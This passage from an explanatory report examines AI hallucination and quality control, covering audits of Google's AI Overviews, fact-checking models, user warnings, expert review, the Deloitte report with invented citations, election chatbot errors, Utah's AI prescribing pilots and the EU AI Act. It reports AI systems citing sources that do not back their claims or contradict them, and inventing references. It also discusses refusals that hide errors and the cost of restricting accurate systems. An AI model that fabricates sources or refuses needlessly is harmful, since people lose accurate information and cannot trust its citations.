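Germain was testing the system, but ordinary users run into the same problem. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes how Google's AI answers led him to believe he had missed something major in an investigation he had finished for ProPublica. The trail involved a fictional website belonging to a real company. The phone numbers listed online for a multinational oil storage firm were also those of a Houston baklava caterer, a Dallas-area taxi service and a gynaecologist's office. A system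 that checks pages only for relevance will miss such signs, which a reporter can notice.

Choosing better websites helps, and Google seems to do some of this. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and looked up the websites' credibility scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Sites cited in the overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. But the first ordinary result was slightly more credible than the overview's sources, at 0.78 against 0.74, so someone who would have read only that result doesn't get better sources from the overview.

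Credibility scores also mostly rate whole websites. A respected newspaper's April Fool's story gets the newspaper's score.

### When the page does not support the claim

A model can also link to the right page and contradict it. Someone asked Google when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The AI Overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists him as an inductee, but stated that there was no record of his induction.

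The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure the accuracy of Google's AI overviews. The newspaper's April 2026 article, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports two rounds of 4,326 searches using questions from SimpleQA. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, with Gemini 2, and 91% of the time in February 2026, with Gemini 3. But the share of right answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

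The 56% includes every overview with at least one unsupported claim. An overview could give the right year for a museum's opening, link to a page that confirms it, and still count as unsupported because it added an unsupported detail about the building. The figure therefore doesn't show how often readers were unable to confirm the answer itself. Oumi also checked claims individually and found support for 67% of them. The 91% covers only the answers to the questions, so extra details in those overviews could still be false.

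In a similar audit of 98,020 claims in AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues found that a much lower share, 11%, lacked proper support. The linked pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

Much of the gap between 33% and 11% probably comes from method. Oumi compared each claim with the passages that Google had marked as its sources, whereas Xu and colleagues used the full text of every linked page. A fact two paragraphs below the marked passage would count as unsupported in the first audit and supported in the second. The questions also differed, with SimpleQA covering obscure facts while two-thirds of the trending searches were about sport and entertainment. Even 11% may be too high, because Xu and colleagues could not read social media posts. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the figure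 would fall to about 5.3%. So for popular searches, between about 5% and 11% of claims lack support, and the share is probably higher for obscure ones.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores differ by no more than about three percentage points on a cleaned-up version that Google made. This answers the objection about mistakes but not the one about what people search for, which also undermines the article's most quoted claim, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That figure applies the error rate to all of Google's 5 trillion searches a year, which gives about 51 million wrong answers an hour. Xu and colleagues got an AI Overview on only 13.7% of their searches. If that share held generally, the total would still be about 7 million an hour, or fewer if everyday questions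 are easier.

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested three legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve documents before answering. The tools gave a false answer, or cited a source that did not support the answer, between 17% and 33% of the time. Those products are more than two years old, so the rates are out of date. LexisNexis said it had not promised perfection, only that all linked legal citations were "hallucination-free". A lawyer who follows such a link will find a real case, but the case may not support the sentence that cites it.

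In an evaluation of CORA, a newer system, physicians rated 61% of its individual sources as supporting its answer. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found at least one supporting source, and on 66% of the others. The sources are therefore a good way to find errors if someone checks them.

### A second model as checker

Developers can have another model check an answer against its sources. The checker usually splits the answer into separate claims, compares each one with the retrieved pages, and flags or removes any that lack support. Both audits of AI Overviews used checkers of this kind, which are fairly good at the comparison. Two people reviewed 100 of the verdicts in Xu and colleagues' audit and agreed with 98.

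The earlier step, splitting the overviews into claims, was less reliable, and the model left out about 17% of the facts in them. A checker can judge nearly every claim correctly and still miss an error in a claim it never received.

A checker that compares answers with pages also can't detect a false page. It would mark Germain's hot-dog title as fully supported. To catch the error, it needs information from another source, and a second model's memory is a poor choice if both models learned from much the same text.

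Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them false, and two other models check them. If each checker catches 80% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, the first leaves 20 false answers and the second leaves 4. But if 50 of the 100 false answers repeat a popular myth that all three models absorbed in training, both checkers pass those 50. They catch all but 2 of the others, so 52 false answers reach users. A third checker of the same kind would remove almost none of them. The developer would see three models agree and might take this as a reason for confidence.

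Checks that don't rely on a model avoid this problem. A program can look up whether a cited article exists in a library catalogue, recompute a sum, or compare a filing deadline with the current statute. These checks are narrow, but they fail for different reasons than the model does, so they catch errors that another model would miss.

### Whether readers open the links

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions along with answers from a fictional chatbot. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three source links, both or neither. The table shows how often people adopted the chatbot's answer.

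| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Source links on their own made people more likely to accept right answers and ten percentage points less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding an explanation almost cancelled the reduction for wrong answers, bringing agreement with them back to 76.9%. Links therefore probably protect users less in real products, since nearly all chatbots explain their answers.

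Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people ended up with the right answer 37% of the time if they opened a link and 24% of the time if they didn't. Some of that gap may come from differences between people who open links and people who don't. The links in this experiment mostly led to accurate, relevant pages, yet people who opened one for a wrong answer still got the question wrong nearly two-thirds of the time. Links also made people more confident in their final answers, including when the chatbot was wrong.

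People click even less outside the laboratory. Fortune (2025) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 8% of Google users who saw an AI summary clicked on an ordinary search result, about half the rate of users who saw no summary. Users clicked on links inside the summary in about 1% of visits. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, so the difference is probably not only due to summaries appearing on questions that need no further reading.

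A source link can be useful even if only one reader in a hundred opens it, because that reader may report the error, but it does little to help the other 99.

### Warnings and hedged wording

Google puts a warning below each overview, saying that AI can make mistakes and that users should double-check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people handle AI advice and found that general warnings like this had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures companies can easily adopt.

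In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) report the most direct test of such warnings. They asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three cases, then showed them advice, labelled as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other diagnosis. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

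The experiment does not fully support the paper's title. The students mostly ignored the advice with or without a warning, so a warning could not have reduced their reliance on it by much. The cases were also ambiguous by design, so following the advice was not clearly a mistake. The margin of error is wide enough to hide a sizeable effect in either direction.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) is a better test of whether a warning helps people tell good advice from bad. Four hundred people answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam and guessed the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some good and some bad, and could change their answers. A reminder to verify the information made people better at telling good advice from bad on the logic questions, but not on the jars. Red highlighting on the words where the model's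 uncertainty was highest made people follow bad advice on the logic questions less often, but they also seemed to use less of the good advice.

So a warning can work, at least over ten minutes. Bo and colleagues point out that people stop noticing a warning that is always displayed. Their participants saw the reminder four times, whereas regular ChatGPT users have seen its notice on every visit for years.

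Hedged wording has worked better, perhaps because it appears on only some answers. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence, which narrowed the gap between the model's accuracy and users' estimates of it. In another study Blanchard and colleagues cite, people caught more errors after reading a description of where the system tended to fail.

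Warnings are more useful when they appear only on doubtful answers. Suppose an application gives 1,000 answers and 90 are wrong. If every answer carries the same warning, the user can infer only that each has a 9% chance of being wrong. Now suppose the application marks only 200 answers as doubtful, and 63 of the 90 errors are among them. A marked answer has a 31.5% chance of being wrong, and an unmarked one about 3.4%. A user with time to check one answer in five can check the marked ones. However, errors the model makes confidently will remain unmarked.

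### Whether a warned user has accepted the risk

Companies that print these notices can argue that users who rely on the product after being warned that it makes mistakes have knowingly taken a risk, and so can't complain when it goes badly. Similarly, a skier who ignores an avalanche warning has less of a claim against the resort.

The argument depends on three features of the avalanche sign: it names a danger on a particular slope, the skier can choose another slope, and the skier is the person who gets buried. A general notice about AI mistakes isn't about any particular answer, so it doesn't help the user judge the one on the screen.

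A company can hardly expect users to follow advice to double-check every AI Overview, because that would mean doing the search the overview exists to replace. Many users also couldn't check well if they tried. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised study in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The language models on their own identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using whatever they would normally use at home.

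Not everyone chooses to use the product, since Google inserts its AI overviews into ordinary searches. Advertising can also undercut a disclaimer, as it did with Bing. Blanchard and colleagues add that disclaimers seem to give companies only limited legal protection.

The argument that a warning shifts responsibility to the user is much stronger when the warning is specific and the user is capable of acting on it. If a research tool tells a lawyer that it could not confirm a particular case and links to the court's register, and the lawyer cites the case without looking, most of the blame belongs to the lawyer. The argument never applies to people who weren't warned, such as an applicant who loses a flat because a landlord believed a chatbot.

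### Review by experts

If ordinary users check badly, an organisation can pay experts to check for them. Experts catch errors, but they also accept wrong output, particularly when it comes with a plausible source.

Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians, most of them experienced dermatologists, answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

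Physicians who had been right often gave up their answer when they thought at least one source supported CORA's wrong one. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been harder to spot. But a safeguard has to work on those errors too, and asking an expert to read the sources adds little protection if a misleading source persuades the expert.

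Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, with physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 of them worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. The researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions shown to one group. That group scored significantly lower than the other, even though about 30% of the participants did not use the advice.

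A reviewer can also make good output worse. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials in which doctors working with an AI system did not reliably outperform the system alone. Suppose, for example, that a model gets 900 of 1,000 diagnoses right. A reviewer catches 40 of the 100 errors but wrongly overrules 45 (5%) of the correct diagnoses, so there are now 105 errors. The review may still be worthwhile if the 40 errors it caught were the dangerous ones, so an organisation needs to know which errors its reviewers catch as well as how many.

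Whether reviewers answer before or after seeing the model's answer probably matters. Physicians in the CORA study had to commit to an answer before they saw the model's. Bo and colleagues used the same order because people who see the advice first may lean on it more. They also tested advice that left out the final answer, so that people had to work it out themselves. People resisted bad advice more often but took longer. A reviewer with an hour to sign off a stack of finished reports has neither protection, because the reports already contain the model's conclusions.

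Review failed altogether on Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm about A$440,000 to examine an IT system that automates penalties for people on welfare, and published the report in July. Christopher Rudge, a welfare law academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited a nonexistent book by one of his colleagues. He found other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee, but maintained that the errors did not affect its findings.

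A large consulting firm and a government department both handled the report, but neither caught the faulty references, which a library search would have exposed. The original listed about 140 references, and checking them all at three minutes each would have taken one person a working day. The difficulty of finding the errors therefore explains little of the failure. Either nobody was assigned to look up the references, or whoever was assigned did not do it. Rudge caught the first error because he knew his colleague's work, and a review process cannot rely on a reader having that knowledge.

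He also noticed that the corrected version sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones. This suggests that the original claim was not based on any particular source, and that someone found sources for it afterwards. Checking that the references exist would not catch this, so a reviewer would have to ask what evidence the writer had when making the claim.

### Correcting errors after release

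User reports help a company find errors that get past its safeguards, but people report only the errors they notice. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, searched for the date of the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death and read in Google's overview that there were no credible reports of it. He noticed the mistake because a headline about the death appeared directly below. Another overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, when it actually opened in May 1986, but no headline below it showed the mistake. A company that counts only complaints will conclude that most of its errors are obvious. To find the others, it has to check a random sample of answers itself.

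Public logs of errors have a similar bias. The researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued 1,434 court cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. Such a list is possible because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check citations. Errors in everyday answers, such as one about a museum, are less likely to be logged because nobody has the same reason to check what a stranger read.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers much of this in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, voluntary guidance from July 2024 that suggests about 200 actions and calls hallucination "confabulation". The profile advises organisations to verify the sources and citations in a system's output before release and during monitoring afterwards, and to document how they check facts. It warns against judging a system from narrow or anecdotal tests. It also recommends channels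 for user feedback, plans for responding to incidents, and a review after each incident to see whether the response worked.

This is sensible advice, and the audits by Oumi and by Xu and colleagues show that even outsiders can follow the part about citations. But the profile sets no limits. Google could follow every relevant suggestion, find that 11% of the claims in its overviews lack support, and release the overviews anyway. Xu and colleagues call for a published target for each subject, which would at least let people see whether the company had met its own standard.

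Fixing a reported error is harder than correcting a line in an encyclopedia, because the application may have no stored sentence to correct. It writes a new answer each time, and the same search can produce a right answer and a wrong one seconds apart. If Google blocks the statement that the Marley museum opened in 1987, someone who asks in late 2026 how old the museum is may still be told 39 years instead of 40, because the block doesn't match that form of the mistake.

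The cause of an error may also lie outside the company. One of the links under the Marley answer led to a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. Until someone corrects the article, a system that retrieves it can pick the wrong year again. If other websites copy the overview, more sources will give the wrong year, and later models may learn it in training. A model update can also undo a fix, even if it improves the system overall. The change from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, for example, made the overviews more accurate but made their claims less likely to have support.

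A developer therefore has to find out why an error occurred before trying to fix it. If the source page was wrong, the developer can stop using it and tell its publisher. If the model misused a correct page, blocking that page would make things worse. In either case, the developer should add the question that produced the error, in several wordings, to a permanent set of tests and run them before every update.

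One run per question is not enough. If an error appears in 5% of responses, a single run will miss it 95% of the time. The developer would need about 60 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

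## Which applications need stricter quality control

Running one question sixty times is worthwhile if the question is about a drug dose, but few developers would do it to check the length of a film. Companies have to decide where to focus their checking, and regulators have to decide where to require it. Both decisions depend on how much harm an application's errors are likely to do before someone corrects them.

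### What raises the stakes

Error cost describes one wrong answer to one question. To judge a whole application, a developer can ask about seven things:

- **Severity:** how bad the worst likely result of an error is.
- **Reversibility:** whether anyone can undo the harm once they discover the error. A student can resit a test, but a voter who misses an election can't vote in it later.
- **Ease of checking:** whether users have the knowledge, time and sources to notice an error before they act on it.
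- **Vulnerability:** whether users are children, ill or frightened, or have nobody else to ask.
- **Third parties:** whether an error harms people who never used the product.
- **Scale:** how many people receive the same error.
- **Downstream use:** whether other software acts on the output before a person sees it.

The table applies these criteria to four applications.

| | Story-writing tool | Homework helper | Medical chatbot | Search summary about a named person |
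|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | A spoiled plot | A lost mark or a lasting misconception | Serious injury or death | A lost job, home or reputation |
| Reversibility | Full | Usually good | Often none | Rarely complete |
| Ease of checking | Seldom matters | Moderate, and a teacher may check | Poor | Good, but few readers try |
| Vulnerability | Usually low | Many users are children | Many users are ill or worried | Low for the reader |
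| Third parties | Few | Few | Sometimes a child or a relative | Nearly all the harm |
| Scale | Each story differs | Pupils share the same questions | Many people share the same symptoms | Everyone who searches for the name |
| Downstream use | Rare | Rare | Health records, prescriptions | Tenant and job screening |

The criteria affect one another, so adding up the worrying cells would be a mistake. A recipe that calls for a kilogram of salt could make someone very ill, but almost any cook would notice the error, so a less serious one that nobody notices can do more damage.

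In a hypothetical example, a homework helper gives 1,000 answers, and 50 are wrong. Pupils and teachers catch 30 of these, and the other 20 do 1 unit of harm each, for a total of 20. A medical chatbot also gives 1,000 answers, and only 10 are wrong. But its users catch one, and the other nine do 50 units of harm each, for a total of 450. The chatbot does more than 20 times the harm with a fifth of the error rate, so a single accuracy target for both would make little sense.

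The search summary is the easiest of the four applications to misjudge. Its readers have little reason to open the links, even though the links make it look safe. The person it describes has a strong motive to check it but may never see it. The need for stricter quality control depends on whether someone with a motive to check the output is able to do so.

These ratings also depend on how people use a product. A novelist who asks a story-writing tool how surgeons treated wounds in 1850 is using it as a reference book and may publish the answer. A medical chatbot that only explains how to pronounce drug names probably does not belong in the third column.

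### Medical advice to the public

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when ordinary people rely on a chatbot. In the randomised study of 1,298 people described earlier, language models did far better alone than members of the public did using the same models. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that doctors wrote detailed scenarios for the study, including a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to name the likely condition and choose a next step, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital.

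Researchers testing chatbots for health advice used ten scenarios, according to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*, and randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use a search engine. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that people with a chatbot chose the right next step less than 44% of the time. The control group did at least as well.

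The researchers identified three problems. People often didn't know which details to give the chatbot. Its answers mixed good and bad suggestions, which users struggled to tell apart. And small changes in wording could change the advice completely. In one example, two people described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed on the brain. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

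Exam questions would not reveal any of these problems, because the question writer has already selected the relevant facts. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, therefore wants developers to test such systems with a wide range of real users before release, much as drug companies run clinical trials.

The trial is weaker evidence for keeping chatbots away from patients. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that none of the models was "ready for deployment in direct patient care". That may well have been true, but the trial compared chatbots with search engines and people's own judgment, not with doctors. If people with chatbots did no better than the control group, the chatbots' makers had no good grounds for promising better decisions. But that result also gives little reason to think people would decide better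 without them. The participants were also acting out symptoms they didn't have, and all three models date from 2024.

### When a system does better than doctors

A study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, described in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), makes the drawbacks of restriction look greater. The company's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports that the system was right 83% of the time on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it reports 80% for the system and 47% for the physicians.

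At the second pair of rates, a hospital that kept the system away from 1,000 emergency patients would lose about 330 correct diagnoses, whereas it would have lost nothing by excluding a system with 40% accuracy. So a restriction that was sensible when models were worse than doctors can become harmful as the models improve, even if the restriction itself is unchanged. This improvement raises the refusal cost used in the confidence threshold.

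It is unclear whether those 330 diagnoses would hold up with real patients. MAI-DxO requests the information it needs, which addresses the first problem in the Oxford trial. But a simulated case answers every question accurately, while a patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand the question, or not mention their drinking. The Oxford models lost most of their accuracy when members of the public used them, and a better system could also lose some.

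A reasonable response to both studies is to treat strict control and restricted access as separate matters. The more accurate a system is, the more it is worth spending to test it on real patients and to keep it available while doctors check its work. A system that does poorly in such tests has little to offer, so it doesn't need elaborate supervision.

### Voting rules

Voting questions deserve strict quality control, even though a wrong polling date causes no physical harm and one lost vote rarely changes a result. The harm can't be undone after election day, and the same error can reach many people in one county. These questions are also hard to answer from memory. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026) points out that voting rules differ between states, often differ between counties, and can change from one election to the next.

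The largest test came shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026) published results for seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The firm Dewey Digital took common election questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to each product verbatim. By late October, it had collected 151,872 answers covering 63 close races.

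In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. The second figure is the better guide to harm because the first includes errors that wouldn't stop anyone from voting, such as a mistake about the history of a state's early voting.

Claude's voting answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If each of the seven products supplied an equal share of the sample, the other four averaged about 7%, which makes an error rate of 33% hard to defend as the best anyone could do.

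Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic told NPR in November that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. Innovating for the Public Good replied that it had got similar results on the ordinary website. Even if Anthropic is right, other companies build products with the developer interface, so a voter-information app built on Claude might lack the same safeguards.

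Several other groups tested chatbots on elections in 2026. ISD collected 2,400 answers from six models about ten states. A study that Nix describes in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. That figure is higher partly because it includes omissions. Failing to mention that voters need to bring identification can matter as much as a false statement.

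Every state has an official election website, and chatbots could prevent much of this harm simply by linking to it, whether or not they answer the question themselves. Yet in tests by the States United Democracy Center, ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to those sites less than half the time.

### News answers

Error rates for news vary so much between studies that a single figure is nearly useless without its definition. Forum AI, which has experts grade chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that almost 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in 5.1% of its answers across all questions. The two studies used different questions and tested different products,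 and longer answers have more chances to contain at least one error. The graders may also have disagreed about what counts as an error.

Forum AI reported that election answers failed 90% of the time, but this figure combines accuracy with bias and choice of sources. An answer could get every fact right and still fail because a grader disliked its sources, so the figure shouldn't be the basis for decisions about factual quality control.

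In a broader 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sourcing, and major inaccuracies in 20%. ChatGPT, for example, named Francis as the current pope months after his death. The study covered 14 languages, so its results don't depend only on how well the products work in English.

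Another result shows how refusals can hide errors. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests chatbots on claims it knows to be false. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard also found that the chatbots declined 31% of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025. Because they stopped declining questions, right answers became more common as well as wrong ones, and the share of responses that avoided the false claim and gave the facts rose from 51% to 65%.

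News answers are usually easier to check than medical ones, but people may be using the chatbot to do the checking. In a poll described by the newsletter Anchor Change, 43% of voters who had used AI for political information, or might, said they would use it to check facts. Only 9% of all voters had ever used AI to learn about politics or decide how to vote, so this is more a warning than a measured harm. (The newsletter's author is also one of Forum AI's experts.)

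The harm from small errors may also add up. AI Democracy Projects tested five models in 2024, and *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), its report on the test, warned that many partly correct answers could make voting seem so complicated that people give up. This effect resembles the cumulative harm of careless speech and is equally hard to measure. According to Northeastern University, half of the answers in that test were inaccurate, so the rates in late 2026 are a clear improvement.

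### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is testing a way to loosen control in stages. On 5 October 2026 a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults, for a subscription that Bruce, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), puts at $4.99 a month. The process works roughly as follows:

1. The patient gives some medical history and uploads photographs of their face.
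2. The system analyses the images and selects a treatment from a preapproved list.
3. The prescription goes to the patient or a pharmacy.
4. The patient checks in every week, and the system passes those who aren't improving to a clinician.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of oversight. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, each day. In the third, a physician reviews a weekly sample. The company's medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the 500 are in addition to the first 100, so physicians stop reviewing every prescription after about 600 patients.

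The treatments are creams and gels, and the pilot leaves out severe acne. These limits matter at least as much as the review. If the system picks the wrong cream, the patient will probably have sore skin or continued acne, which they can see and report at the next check-in. Isotretinoin, an oral drug for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects, so a physician who found a mistaken prescription a week later could be too late.

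The list of treatments limits the harm from a wrong prescription, but not from a wrong diagnosis. If the system mistakes a more serious condition for acne, the patient may spend weeks using a harmless cream instead of getting the right treatment. Reviewers should check the photographs as well as the choice of drug.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. At that rate, physicians would disagree with fewer than 4 prescriptions in the first stage, before anyone used them, and fewer than 20 in the second, after the system had issued them. Most of these disagreements would be differences of opinion, but some might reflect errors.

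One hundred patients are also too few to reveal rare errors. Even if physicians find no serious mistakes among them, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If they find none among 600 patients, the upper limit falls to about 0.5%, which would be reassuring for acne cream but not for a drug that can kill.

Weekly sampling can find a recurring fault in time to help later patients, but it misses most of the patients already affected. Suppose the system issues 200 prescriptions a week, two of them with the same fault, and a physician reviews 20 at random. The chance of seeing the fault is 19% in any one week and 88% over ten weeks. Sampling is therefore reasonable when each error is mild and reversible.

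Utah's earlier pilot is similar but requires physicians to review more patients. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Renewing a prescription takes less judgment than writing a new one, but a mistake with these drugs can do more damage than the wrong cream, so the longer review makes sense. Medical Economics (2026) adds that the pilot excludes higher-risk drugs and those that need regular laboratory tests. It also quotes the company's argument that people who can't get a renewal in time skip doses and raise their risk of a stroke.

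Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At these rates, for every 1,000 patients, the system would renew about 65 prescriptions that a physician would have questioned. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, so the independent review the state has begun will be more informative. The law firm Hooper Lundy describes a challenge to the pilot by Utah's medical licensing board. The state declined to suspend the pilot, partly because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, which they will no longer do after the first stage.

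The number of patients is a poor reason by itself to relax oversight, because a company could treat 600 people and still make too many mistakes. A better rule would also require an error rate below a stated limit, and would send the system back to full review if the rate rose or the company changed the underlying model. Nolla sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes, so officials should have some of the data for such a rule.

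### What counts as review

State officials have started to turn these trials into general rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that they published on 24 November. It has three classes of clinical AI:

- An **assistive** system suggests something, and a clinician decides.
- A **directive** system acts first, following written rules that someone has approved in advance, and a clinician reviews the action later.
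- An **integrated autonomous** system makes diagnoses, chooses treatments or writes prescriptions with no meaningful review by a clinician.

Review is meaningful only if a licensed clinician evaluates each output for the specific patient, and can change it, before it reaches the patient. The draft excludes checking a sample, checking afterwards, and confirming only that a form is complete. It also excludes review in which the output goes ahead unless someone stops it, and review by clinicians who have too many outputs to check or too little time or information.

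Only the first stage of the acne pilot would pass this test. Under the draft, the state could still allow the later stages, with their directive and autonomous systems, through temporary agreements like Nolla's. But a company could no longer describe checking a weekly sample as if a doctor had approved each prescription. The last exclusion is especially valuable because reviewers in a hurry easily accept plausible output.

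For every AI tool, hospitals would also have to record which version they run, which patients they use it on, when a clinician must review its output, and whom to tell when it fails. This would cost little and would help them notice when an update has changed a tool they already tested.

### How European law sorts applications

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. It bans a few practices and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. For some other systems it requires only disclosure, such as telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot, and for most it sets no specific requirements.

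A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is on a list that includes marking exams, selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and influencing how people vote.

The four applications are classified differently here than in the table above. Few duties apply to the story-writing tool. The homework helper isn't high-risk if it explains fractions, but it may be if a school uses it to grade pupils. A chatbot that a company sells for diagnosis is normally a medical device and therefore high-risk. The search summary about a named person usually falls outside the list, despite its severe and hard-to-reverse effects on someone who never used it. A chatbot that gives the wrong polling date probably falls outside as well, because it is meant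 to inform voters, not influence them.

These gaps are odd because the European Commission must weigh criteria close to the seven above when it adds to the list. They include the severity of the harm, the number of people affected, how dependent or vulnerable those people are, and whether anyone can correct the result. The Commission must also consider the system's benefits, so it can take into account what people lose when a system refuses to answer. The Act therefore has suitable criteria, but it applies them to purposes that a provider declares.

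The duties take effect in stages. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the high-risk rules, which were due to start that August.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties for chatbots; the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
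| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed purposes |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Until then, a company that sells a diagnostic chatbot in the EU still has to follow the existing law on medical devices.

### How US regulators treat medical chatbots

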